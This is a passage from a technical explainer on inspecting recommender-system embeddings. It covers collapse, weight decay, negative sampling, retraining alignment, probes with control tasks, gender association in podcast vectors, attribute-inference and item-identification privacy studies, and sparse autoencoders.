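One cause is the way training treats chosen and non-chosen items. Pulling each user towards the items they chose tends to line all the vectors up, and negative examples, which are items the user did not choose, push them apart again. Loveland, Koutra and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Scaling Collaborative Filtering Optimization from the Perspective of Matrix Rank*, prove that training with the pull alone makes the largest singular value grow relative to the second. They then compared BPR, which uses one negative example per choice, with DirectAU, a training objective (or loss) that spreads all users away from each other and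 does the same for items:

| Dataset | Stable rank, BPR | Stable rank, DirectAU | NDCG@20, BPR | NDCG@20, DirectAU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-1M (films) | 12.9 | 21.1 | 0.194 | 0.236 |
| Yelp (businesses) | 7.5 | 14.4 | 0.047 | 0.071 |
| Gowalla (places) | 9.4 | 40.7 | 0.092 | 0.132 |
| Amazon (books) | 6.5 | 31.9 | 0.046 | 0.078 |

The stable ranks varied by less than 2% across three seeds, so the differences are not noise. But the two losses also differ in other ways, so the higher rank may not have caused the higher accuracy. A further experiment is better evidence that rank affects accuracy. When the researchers rewarded high stable rank early in BPR training, NDCG rose by 2% on MovieLens and 22% on Amazon books, a much larger and sparser dataset. With DirectAU, which already spreads the vectors, the same reward sped up training but barely changed accuracy.

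Stable rank can fall without users becoming alike. The user vectors u = (3, 1) and v = (1, 3) have a stable rank of 1.25. Adding (10, 10) to both lowers it to about 1.01, although they are as far apart as before. Medepalli (2026), in *Between-User Collapse Under Popularity-Biased Feedback*, argues that earlier studies confused this kind of shared shift with users becoming alike, and recommends subtracting the average user vector before measuring. The distinction is useful, but a shared shift can also make recommendations more alike. Here it adds 30 to both users' scores for A and B and 10 to their scores for C, and a large enough shift of this kind would outweigh their individual tastes.

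Medepalli simulated 50 rounds of recommendation and retraining on MovieLens-25M. With regularisation weak enough for a usable recommender, the spread between users (the logarithm of a volume) fell by 1.75%; with random recommendations, it rose by 4.5%. No recommendation measure tracked the decline, and different users' lists became less alike, with their overlap falling from about 0.11 to between 0.07 and 0.08. An attempt to restore the lost directions reduced NDCG@10 from 0.056 to 0.050. The spread shrank sharply only when regularisation was heavy enough to damage the recommender. These results come from one dataset, and unpopular items had disappeared from the lists by the third round, so the simulation could not detect later harm to them.

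Collapse also occurs in newer designs. Li, Ning and colleagues (*Expand More, Shrink Less*, 2026) measured stable rank inside models that predict ad clicks. In two older models, the rank fell with every layer. In RankMixer, a recent large design, one type of layer raised it and the next lowered it again, so on one dataset it ended only marginally higher than at the input. The researchers' modified version kept the rank higher and improved AUC by just over 0.001, which they consider a substantial gain for this task.

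Each row in that study's table of vectors represents a group of input fields in a single prediction, not a user. A low rank therefore means that the model represents different inputs, perhaps a device and a product category, in similar ways. It is not evidence that the model represents users similarly. *SpecFormer* (2026) applies a related check to transformer recommenders by adding up the singular values from largest to smallest and measuring how quickly the total approaches 100%.

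The remedies depend on the design. *Understanding DNNs in Feature Interaction Models* (2026) reports that adding deep layers reduces collapse, whereas Li and colleagues found that some deep layers lower the rank. Both can be true, because a network may compress its own output while its training signal keeps the stored embeddings spread out. Graph recommenders can also collapse because they repeatedly mix each user's vector with those of the user's items, and each item's vector with those of its users, which suppresses the weaker directions. *Multimodal Decoupling for Diversified Recommendation through Semantic and Structural Shaping* (2026) finds that also mixing similar items with each other preserves more of these directions.

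Several groups have found collapse in different kinds of recommender, so the finding is well replicated. It is much less certain whether users would notice it.

### Regularisation and rarely seen items

A penalty on long vectors has most effect where there are few records to counteract it. Suppose a user has watched m films, each film's vector is the single number 1, and the target score is 1. The best number p for the user minimises

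m(1 − p)² + λp²

which gives p = m/(m + λ). With λ = 10, a user who has watched two films gets 0.17 and a user who has watched 100 gets 0.91. By the same calculation, rarely watched films get short vectors, and therefore scores close to zero for everyone. A user's vector length doesn't affect that user's own ranking, because it multiplies all the scores by the same factor. It does affect comparisons between users by dot product or distance.

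Training in small batches has a similar effect for a different reason. Developers usually apply the penalty as weight decay, which shrinks every vector slightly at each step, including those of items that are not in the current batch. Loveland, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Weight Decay in Collaborative Filtering*, give the probability that a batch of size B, drawn from E interactions, includes an item with d interactions:

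P = 1 − (1 − B/E)^d

With a million interactions and batches of 1,000, P, the chance that a film appears in a batch, is 63% for a film with 1,000 viewings and 1% for a film with ten. Both films' vectors shrink at every step, but the ranking loss updates only films in the batch. If the loss depends only on cosines, that update is at right angles to the film's vector and so makes it slightly longer, just as the hypotenuse of a right-angled triangle is longer than either of the other sides. When the expected growth in their formula equals the expected shrinkage, the length is roughly proportional to the fourth root of P, so the popular film's vector would be about 2.8 times as long as the rare one's.

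The experiments support this account. With moderate weight decay, the length of item vectors rose with popularity under both BPR and DirectAU, even though DirectAU's loss does not depend on length. Without weight decay, the correlation was weak. As a control, the researchers applied decay only to the items in each batch, so that rare items no longer shrank between updates. DirectAU's accuracy was then about the same as with no decay, so weight decay had evidently helped by encoding popularity in vector length.

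As weight decay increased, the models got better at ranking the most popular 5% of items and worse at ranking the least popular 80%. Overall accuracy changed considerably with DirectAU but much less with BPR, so a developer looking only at overall accuracy could easily have missed the trade-off. The researchers then removed weight decay and instead set the initial vector lengths according to popularity. Adjusting how strongly popularity affected these lengths raised DirectAU's accuracy on unpopular items relative to popular ones by 76% on average, while overall accuracy rose by only 1.7%.

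The link between weight decay and length held for four datasets and several losses, and Loveland and colleagues cite earlier work that also connected length with popularity. The link is well supported for matrix factorisation but doesn't carry over to every design. The accuracy of LightGCN, a graph recommender, changed little with weight decay. *RankUp* (2026), a paper on large advertising models, describes a related imbalance in which popular items dominate the embedding space and rare ones receive too few updates.

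Cosine similarity removes the effect of vector length, but not necessarily that of popularity. Medepalli cites a 2026 proof by Liu and colleagues that BPR also arranges item vectors along a dominant popularity direction. Two films may therefore have a high cosine similarity partly because both are popular.

### Which negative examples training uses

Word2vec is the word-vector method that Item2Vec adapts to items, with sessions in place of sentences. For two items that occur close together in a session, training raises the dot product of their vectors. It lowers the dot product between an item and randomly drawn negative examples. The probability of drawing an item with frequency f is proportional to f^α, where α is a setting. Compare a song played 10,000 times with one played 100 times:

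- At α = 0.75, the usual default, training draws the popular song 32 times as often.
- At α = 0, it draws both equally often.
- At α = −0.5, it draws the popular song one tenth as often.

The default comes from research on language, where the most frequent words, such as "the", carry little meaning. Caselles-Dupré, Lesaint and Royo-Letelier (2018), in *Word2vec applied to Recommendation*, trained about 300,000 models to see whether it suits recommendation. They used two sets of listening sessions, purchases from an online retailer and clicks on a news site. The task was to find a user's next item among the ten nearest neighbours of the previous one:

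| Data | Hit@10, default settings | All tuned except α | All tuned | Best α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Music 1 | 11.2% | 22.2% | 23.8% | −0.5 |
| Music 2 | 8.1% | 14.4% | 15.7% | −0.5 |
| Retail | 22.2% | 26.2% | 26.3% | 1 |
| News clicks | 3.1% | 24.1% | 26.3% | −1 |

Tuning α added at most about two percentage points. Most of the improvement came from other settings, including the number of passes over the data, which rose from 5 to between 90 and 150. The number of dimensions (from 50 to 200), the number of negative examples and the learning rate each seemed unimportant for accuracy, changing it by less than 2%.

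Caselles-Dupré and colleagues suggest why negative values of α suit music. The positive examples are mostly popular songs, so if the negative examples are mostly unpopular ones, the model learns to separate songs by popularity. This helps because songs in a listening session tend to be similarly popular. The explanation is plausible, but they chose the settings by hit rate and did not examine the vectors to test it.

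A later study measured some of the side effects. Quadrana, Larreche-Mouly and Mauch (2022), in *Multi-objective Hyper-parameter Optimization of Behavioral Song Embeddings*, tuned word2vec at Apple on a 1% sample of streaming data and on LFM-1b, a public set of a billion plays. They tuned five settings, including α and the number of dimensions. Besides the hit rate among the 100 nearest neighbours, they measured genre separation, the ratio of the spread between genres to the spread within them:

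| Tuned for | Hit@100, Apple | Genre separation, Apple | Hit@100, LFM-1b | Genre separation, LFM-1b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (defaults) | 0.354 | 927 | 0.377 | 520 |
| Hit rate | 0.373 | 1,033 | 0.449 | 382 |
| Genre separation | 0.300 | 2,006 | 0.378 | 1,293 |
| Both | 0.377 | 1,495 | 0.443 | 623 |

On LFM-1b, tuning for hit rate reduced genre separation by 27%, but on Apple's data it increased separation by 11%. More accurate song vectors can therefore separate genres better or worse. The LFM-1b result is less certain because each song's genre label was its artist's first listed genre.

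The third row is the most useful for an inspector. On LFM-1b, the settings tuned for genre had almost the same hit rate as the defaults but two and a half times the genre separation. The separation measure uses straight-line distances, so some of the difference may come from the lengths of the vectors rather than their directions.

Tuning also redistributed accuracy between popular and less popular songs. Quadrana and colleagues divided Apple's songs into five popularity bands with equal numbers of plays and looked at pairs of consecutive songs from the same band. With settings tuned for both objectives, the hit rate rose from 0.24 to 0.31 in the most popular band but fell from 0.98 to 0.71 in the least popular. They describe this as a desirable balancing of performance across bands, though listeners who prefer obscure songs might disagree.

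Both studies chose settings by performance on fixed tasks, not by open-ended inspection. Quadrana and colleagues also optimised genre separation, which they computed from the vectors, but they had set that target in advance too. Both studies found that the default settings are poor for recommendation, which is the best-replicated result. The best value of α varied between datasets, and its effect on an item's neighbours remains largely unmeasured.

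### Retraining on newer data

Vectors from separate training runs cannot be mixed. Suppose a second run produces the same vectors as the first, but rotated by a quarter turn. Film A moves from (2, 1) to (−1, 2), B from (1, 2) to (−2, 1) and C from (1, 0) to (0, 1). The new film vectors work with the new user vectors. But with the old user vector u = (3, 1), the films score −1, −5 and 1 instead of 7, 5 and 3, so u's least preferred film ranks first. Offline accuracy tests don't detect this problem because they test each run with its own users and items.

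This is a practical problem for companies that use the vectors as inputs to other models. *Orthogonal Low Rank Embedding Stabilization* (Zielnicki and Hsiao, 2025), a paper from Netflix, considers an application that samples 10 million users a day and trains on three months of their vectors. Retraining the recommender from scratch every day would mean recomputing about 900 million vectors each time.

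Their solution has two steps:

1. They rewrite the user and item vectors of each run using singular value decomposition. This puts the dimensions in order of strength and gives users and items the same overall size along each one. The dot products do not change.
2. They use orthogonal Procrustes alignment to rotate the rewritten item vectors towards those of a reference run, and apply the same rotation to the users. They fit the rotation on items because they expect items to be more stable than users.

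The first step also removes the arbitrary rescaling that makes some cosine similarities meaningless. If two sets of vectors produce identical scores, the step converts them to the same vectors, except that signs may differ, and the vectors may also differ if two dimensions are exactly equal in strength. An inspector could use the step for that purpose alone, although splitting size equally between users and items is a convention.

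Zielnicki and Hsiao tested the method on a transformer recommender trained at three dates. Cosine similarities compare the same user or item at two dates. List agreement compares rankings made entirely from the first run with rankings that combine the first run's items with a later run's users:

| Comparison with the first run | Before alignment | After alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Same user, 2 weeks later | 0.013 | 0.82 |
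| Same user, 4 weeks later | 0.014 | 0.75 |
| Same item, 2 weeks later | 0.042 | 0.82 |
| Same item, 4 weeks later | 0.095 | 0.82 |
| List agreement, 2 weeks later | 0.035 | 0.62 |
| List agreement, 4 weeks later | 0.041 | 0.53 |

A user's representation bears little resemblance to the same user's representation from a run two weeks later until the two runs are aligned. Alignment restores most of the resemblance, but mixing representations from the two runs still produces noticeably different recommendation lists. The paper gives no baseline from two seeds trained on the same data, so we can't tell how much of the remaining gap comes from changes in users' tastes over the two weeks.

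Netflix uses this kind of alignment for its recommendation foundation model, a large model whose vectors are used in many applications. According to ZenML's *LLMOps database*, a collection of summaries of company projects, the vectors drift during daily fine-tuning even though each day's training starts from the previous day's model. Netflix maps each day's vectors into the same space so other models can use them consistently.

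Continued training can also affect old and new items differently. *Low-Rank Embedding Adaptation for Models with Expanding Vocabularies* reports that when developers add items to a sequence model such as SASRec and continue training, the model overfits the old items while still improving on the new ones. An average over all items can hide the overfitting, and stopping early to protect the old items leaves the new ones undertrained.

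That separate runs produce incompatible vectors follows from the mathematics, and Netflix's measurements confirm it at scale.

| Setting | Expected change | Check |
|---|---|---|
| More dimensions | Less popular recommendations and wider coverage | Average popularity and coverage of the lists at equal accuracy |
| More negative examples, or a loss that spreads vectors | Variation along more directions | Stable rank, with and without subtracting the average vector |
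| Stronger weight decay | Longer vectors for popular items than for rare ones | Vector length against number of interactions; accuracy by popularity band |
| Different α in word2vec | Popular and rare items more or less separate, depending on the data | Popularity of nearest neighbours; hit rate by popularity band |
| Retraining from a new random start | Incompatible coordinates | Same-item cosine after alignment, compared with two seeds on the same data |
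| Continued training with new items | Overfitting of old items while new ones improve | Held-out accuracy for old and new items separately |

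## Testing whether a chosen attribute is represented

Neighbour lists, maps and measures such as stable rank describe the overall arrangement of the vectors. A probe can test whether the vectors represent a particular attribute, such as a user's age group or whether a film is a comedy. It is a small classifier trained to predict the attribute from the vectors.

### Training a linear probe

Suppose some users have stated their age in a profile that the recommender does not take in. The inspector can test whether the user vectors represent age group as follows:

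1. Collect the vector of every user with a known label, here "under 35" or "35 and over". For a sequence model, run each saved history through the model and take the activation from the same layer and position every time. The recommender's own parameters stay fixed throughout.
2. Split the users at random, for example 80% for training the probe and 20% for testing it. If there are several vectors per user, put them all on the same side, because otherwise the probe can score well by recognising individuals. For an attribute of films, split by film and keep different editions of a film together.
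3. Fit a logistic regression to the training users. It learns a weight for each coordinate, w, and a constant, b. The predicted probability that a user with vector x is under 35 is then 1/(1 + e^−(w·x + b)).
4. Choose the probe's own settings, and the layer if there are several candidates, using only the training users.
5. Count how often the probe is right about the test users.

In the running example, suppose u = (3, 1) is under 35 and v = (1, 3) is not. With weights (1, −1) and b = 0, u has a total of 2 and a probability of 0.88, and v has a total of −2 and a probability of 0.12.

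Arbitrary scaling is less of a problem for a linear probe than for cosine similarity. If rescaling changes u to (6, 0.5) and v to (2, 1.5), a probe with weights (0.5, −2) still gives totals of 2 and −2. New weights can compensate for any rotation or rescaling, unless a strong penalty on the weights prevents it. The inspector still has to train a new probe for each model and seed, because the coordinates of separate runs don't match.

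### Accuracy and the majority class

Suppose the test set has 1,000 users, of whom 780 are under 35. Two probes both have an accuracy of 80%:

| | Correct among 780 younger users | Correct among 220 older users | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always guess "under 35" | 780 | 0 | 78% | 50% |
| Probe P | 770 | 30 | 80% | 56% |
| Probe Q | 640 | 160 | 80% | 77% |

Giving the same answer for every user can reach 78% accuracy without using the vectors, so 80% is only a small improvement. Probe P does little more than this and misses 190 of the 220 older users, while Probe Q identifies most of them. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies within the two groups, distinguishes the two probes and is 50% for any constant guess.

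MovieLens-1M has a similar imbalance, since 71.7% of its users are men. In *Privacy and Fairness in Recommender Systems via Adversarial Training of User Representations* (2018), a probe predicted gender from user vectors with up to 77.8% accuracy, about six percentage points better than always guessing "male". *RAID* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) reports a balanced accuracy of 75% for two other recommenders on the same data. This is stronger evidence, because always guessing "male" would give a balanced accuracy of 50%.

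### Control tasks and other baselines

A simple control is to shuffle the labels among the users and repeat the whole procedure many times. The scores should centre on what guessing would achieve. If they are higher, the procedure probably contains a mistake, such as the same users appearing in both parts of the split. The spread of the scores indicates how large a difference chance can produce.

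Shuffling does not reveal whether a powerful probe has worked out the attribute by itself from details that happen to be in the vectors. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, addressed this problem for language models. Their probes predicted each word's part of speech from a model's internal vectors. For the control task, they gave every distinct word a random tag, which it kept wherever it occurred, so a probe could succeed only by memorising words. They call the difference between the two accuracies selectivity:

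| Probe | Part of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large network is as accurate as the linear probe on real tags, but it learns random ones almost as well, so its accuracy is much weaker evidence about the vectors. Measuring selectivity also reversed the ranking of the model's first two layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on the first layer (97.2% versus 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 versus 26.0).

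Control tasks, which check whether a probe can learn random labels, need some adjustment for recommenders. In language tasks, a probe can memorise a word's random label because the word recurs in the test sentences. Test users are new to the probe, so it cannot learn random labels for them. The control label therefore has to depend on something that recurs, such as the last film in a user's history. If a probe predicts these labels as well as it predicts age group, it may only be identifying films.

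*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to classify a language model's internal states as successes or failures. In its experiment, states from early in a chain of reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. As one control, the researchers shuffled the real labels among states from the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, with an average gain in AUC of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for another. For a recommender, the equivalent is to shuffle age labels among users with equally long histories. If the real labels give no better result than the shuffled ones, the probe has learned nothing about age beyond its relation to history length.

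*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises selectivity because the best solution to a control task is pure memorisation, which makes it a poor match for a real linguistic task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that scored 74% on random tags and therefore looked unselective, although other tests indicated the opposite. Vectors that make it easy to identify a word also make its random tag easy to learn, so the probe may not be the only cause of a high score on random tags. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who already has the vectors, which penalises complex probes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still recommends selectivity, but goes too far in treating a high value as a sign that the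 vectors encode the property itself, since they may encode something correlated with it.

A third control is to probe a copy of the recommender with its random starting parameters. In a sequence model, even random item vectors distinguish one film from another, so the untrained model's output still contains information about the user's history. In matrix factorisation, an untrained user vector has no connection to what the user did, so the probe should do no better than chance and the control is only useful for catching mistakes.

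The inspector should also train the same logistic regression on a few simple statistics, such as the length of each history and the average popularity of its items. If these statistics give a balanced accuracy of 70% and the vectors give 72%, the vectors add little. A probe on the full history indicates how much information about the attribute the history contains.

The same method can test what a chat assistant infers about its users. An inspector could label conversations by the user's age and train a probe on the language model's activations at the end of each message. A baseline that predicts age from the words alone is essential, because a mention of grandchildren, for example, already suggests the user's age. If the baseline does as well as the probe, the probe gives no evidence that the model has inferred anything further.

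### Recoverable information and information the model uses

If a probe beats all these controls, the attribute can be recovered from the vectors, but the recommender doesn't necessarily use it. Suppose we add a third coordinate to every vector, set to 5 for users under 35, −5 for all other users and 0 for every film. User u becomes (3, 1, 5) and film A becomes (2, 1, 0), and the score is still 7. A probe could predict age group perfectly from the third coordinate, but changing a user's third coordinate would not affect any recommendations. In matrix factorisation, a penalty on vector length would remove this unused coordinate, but a deep model may encode a lot of information that has little effect on its scores.

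The vectors may represent age only indirectly. If older users watch more films from the 1980s, a direction for 1980s films will predict age. To check for this, the inspector can test the probe within groups of users who watched similar numbers of such films.

A negative result is weak evidence that the attribute is absent. The labels may be too few or wrong, or the information may be in another layer. A linear probe also misses some patterns. If younger users are at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and older ones at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), no straight line separates the groups, though a small neural network could. A negative result is stronger evidence if the same procedure, with the same number of labels, recovers another attribute that the vectors are known to represent.

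### Histories of popular and rare items

In *Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences*, Schirmer, Martynec and colleagues (2026) used probes to find where SASRec represents a user's taste for popular or niche items. They trained models with three attention blocks and 64 dimensions on MovieLens-1M, MovieLens-20M, visits to places in Tokyo from Foursquare, and beer reviews from RateBeer.

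The probe's training data came from artificial users. The researchers made 5,000 histories by drawing random items from the most popular tenth of the catalogue, and another 5,000 from the least popular tenth. Each history had 100 items, or 200 for Foursquare. They then trained a linear probe to tell the two kinds of history apart from the activations at each block and position.

Accuracy on held-out artificial users rose to nearly 100% soon after the start of the history. It was generally higher for later blocks than for earlier ones. The difference was largest on Foursquare, the smallest dataset, while all three blocks were almost perfect on MovieLens-20M.

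The task was easy because each history contained only popular items or only rare ones, which is seldom true of real histories. Random vectors might be enough to solve it. Suppose the popular and rare groups each contain a tenth of the MovieLens-1M catalogue, about 341 films. Each film has a random vector of 64 numbers, and each history is represented by the average of 100 vectors from one group. The two groups will have slightly different averages by chance, and this difference alone would let a linear rule classify about 99.9% of the histories correctly.

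SASRec does not simply average its inputs, so an untrained copy might do much worse, but Schirmer and colleagues do not report that control or one with shuffled labels. There is some evidence that training matters, because random vectors would give only about 62% accuracy with a single film, whereas the reported accuracy is already close to 100% after very few items.

The results for real users are less impressive. Here the researchers predicted a different quantity, the gap between the popularity of a user's recommendations and that of the user's history. The table gives R², the share of the variation in this gap that a linear model could predict from the activations. It also shows what happened when they steered the model, adding a vector that points from popular histories towards rare ones:

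| Dataset | R² for the gap | Misalignment, steering adapted to each user | Misalignment, same steering for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foursquare | 0.18 | −4% | +143% |
| MovieLens-1M | 0.43 | −16% | +106% |
| MovieLens-20M | 0.64 | −9% | −10% |
| RateBeer | 0.22 | −9% | Worse |

Misalignment compares the whole popularity distribution of a user's recommendations with that of the user's history. The steering strength was the largest that reduced NDCG by no more than 10%. Adapted steering used the predicted gap to set how far and in which direction to push each user's activation. Pushing every user towards rare items made the recommendations less popular, but on three datasets it moved them further from what users had chosen before. SASRec's recommendations were already mostly less popular than the users' histories on the two MovieLens datasets and RateBeer.

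The steering results add something that the probe could not provide, since they show that moving activations along this direction changes the recommendations.

### Concept activation vectors

Age and popularity have fairly clear labels, but people disagree about which films are funny or violent. Göpfert, Haig and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Personalized Semantics for Soft Attributes in Recommender Systems*, looked for such attributes with concept activation vectors, a method first developed for image classifiers. A concept activation vector is the weight vector of a linear probe, used as the direction in which the attribute increases.

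The labels came from tags that MovieLens users had given to films. For a tag such as "violent", the researchers paired each film a user had tagged "violent" with films to which the same user had given only other tags. They trained the direction to score the "violent" film higher in each pair. Comparing films within one user's tags allows for differences in how strict users are about applying a tag. For example, if the direction is (1, −0.5), films A = (2, 1), B = (1, 2) and C = (1, 0) score 1.5, 0 and 1. A user who calls anything above 1.25 violent will tag only A, and one with a threshold of 0.5 will tag A and C. Both users' tags are consistent with the ranking A, C, B, even though the users disagree about whether C is violent.

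For 164 common tags, directions from item vectors learned by matrix factorisation put 80% of held-out pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure was 91% for "sci-fi" and 78% for "funny". Directions from the hidden layers of a separate two-tower model averaged 82%.

The split should have been stricter, because a film could appear in both the training and test data with tags from different users, so a probe might have memorised films. The study also included a made-up tag, whether a film came out in an odd year, which works as a control task. This is a fixed property of each film that should have nothing to do with taste, and the direction for it ordered only 50.5% of pairs correctly.

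Sometimes people mean different things by the same tag. One user's "funny" may be slapstick and another's may be political satire. To separate such meanings, Göpfert and colleagues divide users into groups and train a direction for each. They then move every user to the group whose direction best fits that user's tags, and repeat until the groups settle. They tested this on tags they had merged on purpose:

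| Tag | One direction | Several directions |
|---|---|---|
| "Monsters" (zombies, ghosts or vampires) | 72% | 89% |
| "Relationship" (family, friendship or love story) | 63% | 84% |
| Horror | 79% | 83% |
| Odd year | 51% | 59% |

The odd-year tag gained nine points although it has only one meaning, so a gain of that size may come from overfitting. The merged tags gained about twice as much.

One of the paper's simulations gives reason to doubt its claim that an attribute with no good direction is of limited use for expressing preferences. In the simulation, users applied a single tag to three different attributes, all of which affected their ratings. One direction for the tag ordered only 62% of pairs correctly, while separate directions ordered 92%. An inspector who tried only one direction could easily have concluded that the model had learned little about any of the three attributes.

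### Association with a sensitive attribute

A podcast's vector can be closer to the vectors of male users or to those of female users. *Evaluation Framework for Understanding Sensitive Attribute Association Bias* (Beattie, Lin and colleagues, 2023) adapts measures from research on word vectors to test for this in a podcast recommender at Spotify.

The basic measure, entity attribute association, is an item's average cosine similarity to one group of users minus its average cosine similarity to another. If u is the only woman and v the only man in the running example, film C has an association of 0.95 − 0.32 = 0.63 with women. An alternative is the item's cosine similarity to a gender direction, which can be either the difference between the two groups' average vectors or the weights of a linear probe.

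Both measures depend on the scale of each dimension. Film A's association is 0.99 − 0.71 = 0.28, which leans towards women. After the rescaling that leaves every score unchanged, it is 0.52 − 0.89 = −0.37, which leans towards men. An inspector should therefore check that training determines the scale before calling an item male or female.

Beattie and colleagues used data on 9,500 women and 9,500 men, and trained the recommender both with and without gender as an input. When gender was an input, a linear probe recovered it from user vectors with 99% accuracy. When it wasn't, accuracy was still about 82%, compared with 50% for guessing, so the vectors still contained information about gender. Classifiers could also predict a user's gender from the average vector of three podcasts in the user's history, with 83% accuracy whether or not gender was an input to the recommender.

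The researchers then compared sports podcasts, which have a mostly male audience, with true crime podcasts, which have a mostly female audience. The difference in gender association was large and statistically significant. Removing gender as an input reduced the standardised difference only from 1.81 to 1.78.

They also conclude that sports podcasts have a much stronger gender association than true crime. They base this on the sum of the associations of all the podcasts in each genre, so a genre with more podcasts gets a larger total. The total for sports is nearly six times that for true crime. When the gender direction is computed from group averages, the average cosine with it is only 1.7 times as large for sports as for true crime (0.234 and 0.138). When the direction comes from a probe trained on randomly chosen users, the two averages are almost equal (0.142 and 0.132).

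The choice of direction also affects whether removing gender appears to have helped. True crime's association with gender fell slightly, from 0.138 to 0.129, when measured using the group averages, but rose from 0.132 to 0.182 when measured using the probe. A third type of direction, based on random pairs of men and women, failed one of the researchers' significance tests. The researchers sensibly recommend trying several directions. Even a robust association may only reflect who listens to what, and these measures can't show whether the recommender exaggerates those listening differences.

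### Personal attributes in user vectors

A user vector can reveal things the user never disclosed, which is a risk if a company shares vectors with partners or an attacker obtains them. Feng and colleagues measured this risk with three recommenders: DMF, a deep form of matrix factorisation, along with NCF and LightGCN. They trained a neural network on the vectors and attributes of 80% of users and tested it on the rest. The balanced accuracies were:

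| Dataset | Attribute | Guessing | DMF | NCF | LightGCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-1M | Gender | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| MovieLens-1M | Age, three groups | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Last.fm-360K (music) | Gender | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Last.fm-360K (music) | Age, three groups | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| LFM-2B (music) | Gender | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| LFM-2B (music) | Age, three groups | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.34 |

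The same method predicted age on the other music dataset, so its failure on LFM-2B does not mean that musical taste is unrelated to age. LFM-2B had far fewer users and many more items, which may have made age harder to recover.

The paper's main subject is RAID, a defence that trains the recommender to give different groups of users similarly distributed vectors. With DMF on Last.fm-360K, RAID reduced the balanced accuracy for gender from 0.71 to 0.49, while NDCG@10 stayed at 0.053. Whatever had made gender recoverable was evidently unnecessary for that level of recommendation accuracy. On MovieLens-1M, RAID lowered DMF's NDCG@10 by about 12%. Results varied widely for a rival defence that trains the recommender against an attacker. With NCF on Last.fm-360K, it raised the accuracy for gender from 0.72 to 0.98.

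An attacker may not need the vectors to infer a user's attributes. *Multi-Scenario User Profile Construction via Recommendation Lists* (2026) reports using recommendations to predict the gender of MovieLens-1M users with 76% accuracy, and which of seven age groups they belong to with 47%. Always guessing the largest group in that dataset would give about 72% and 35%, so using the recommendations improved accuracy more for age than for gender.

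### Identifying items from text embeddings

Some recommenders represent an item by embedding its description with an off-the-shelf language model. Companies sometimes treat these vectors as safe to share because nobody can read them. *Encoded but Exposed* (Beková and Alves, 2026) tested whether an attacker could identify the items from their vectors.

The attack requires no trained probe. The attacker runs public titles or descriptions through the same language model and ranks them by cosine similarity to each leaked vector. The researchers tried six language models on films from MovieLens and books from Goodreads. The table shows the range of mean reciprocal ranks for catalogues of 5,000 items, where guessing would give about 0.002:

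| Text behind the leaked vectors | Attacker's text | Films | Books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title and description | Title | 0.91–0.99 | 0.64–0.90 |
| Description | Title | 0.69–0.88 | 0.34–0.59 |
| Description | Separately written description | 0.61–0.73 | 0.33–0.61 |
| Description without names | Title | 0.06–0.09 | 0.19–0.31 |
| Description without names | Separately written description | 0.32–0.37 | 0.32–0.39 |

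Removing names and other identifiers from the descriptions made the attack much harder but also made rating predictions less accurate. The attack assumes the attacker knows which language model produced the vectors. In preliminary tests, Beková and Alves could identify the right model among the candidates they tried.

These vectors come from text alone, so the results do not apply to vectors that a recommender learns from behaviour. Film titles are public, but users are at risk if a company releases viewing records with vectors in place of titles. An attacker who knew a few of a person's film ratings could often find that person's full record by matching the films to the vectors. Removing names from the descriptions gave substantial protection only against attackers who had nothing but titles.

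## Finding attributes that nobody chose in advance

A probe can only test for an attribute that someone has thought of and labelled, but a sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It rewrites each vector as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a learned set. The inspector then tries to work out what each feature represents.

The method assumes that the vectors really are sums of a few common ingredients. Kozaczuk and colleagues give a reason to expect this. They suppose that a service's users share a limited number of behaviour patterns, such as buying for a dog or for a new baby, and that each user follows only a few of them. If a user's vector is the average of the vectors of the products they bought, then it is approximately

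u ≈ Σ w_k d_k

where w_k is the share of the user's purchases that belong to pattern k, and d_k is the average vector of that pattern's products. Someone whose purchases are 70% for a dog and 30% for a baby has a vector of about 0.7 times the dog direction plus 0.3 times the baby direction. For simple averages this follows from arithmetic, but for vectors from a deep network it is a hypothesis. There may also be more patterns than dimensions. Their directions then can't all be at right angles, so PCA, whose directions always are, can't find them.

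### From a vector to a sparse code and back

A basic sparse autoencoder works in three steps:

1. The encoder multiplies the vector by a learned table, adds a constant for each feature and replaces negative results with zero: z = ReLU(W u + b). The result z is the sparse code, which lists the strength of every feature and is mostly zeros.
2. The decoder adds up the features' directions, each multiplied by its strength: û = Σ z_j d_j. Every direction d_j has length one.
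3. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to reduce the loss ‖u − û‖² + λ Σ z_j. The first part measures how far the reconstruction is from the original vector, and the second penalises large total strength. The developer chooses λ.

Suppose training has produced three features for the two-dimensional vectors of the running example:

d₁ = (0.8, −0.6), d₂ = (0.6, 0.8), d₃ = (−0.8, 0.6)

For simplicity, the encoder here uses the same three directions, with constants of zero. The dot products of u = (3, 1) with them are 1.8, 2.6 and −1.8, so u's code is (1.8, 2.6, 0). The decoder returns 1.8 d₁ + 2.6 d₂ = (3, 1), which is u. User v = (1, 3) has the code (0, 3, 1). Both users have the second feature, but only u has the first and only v has the third.

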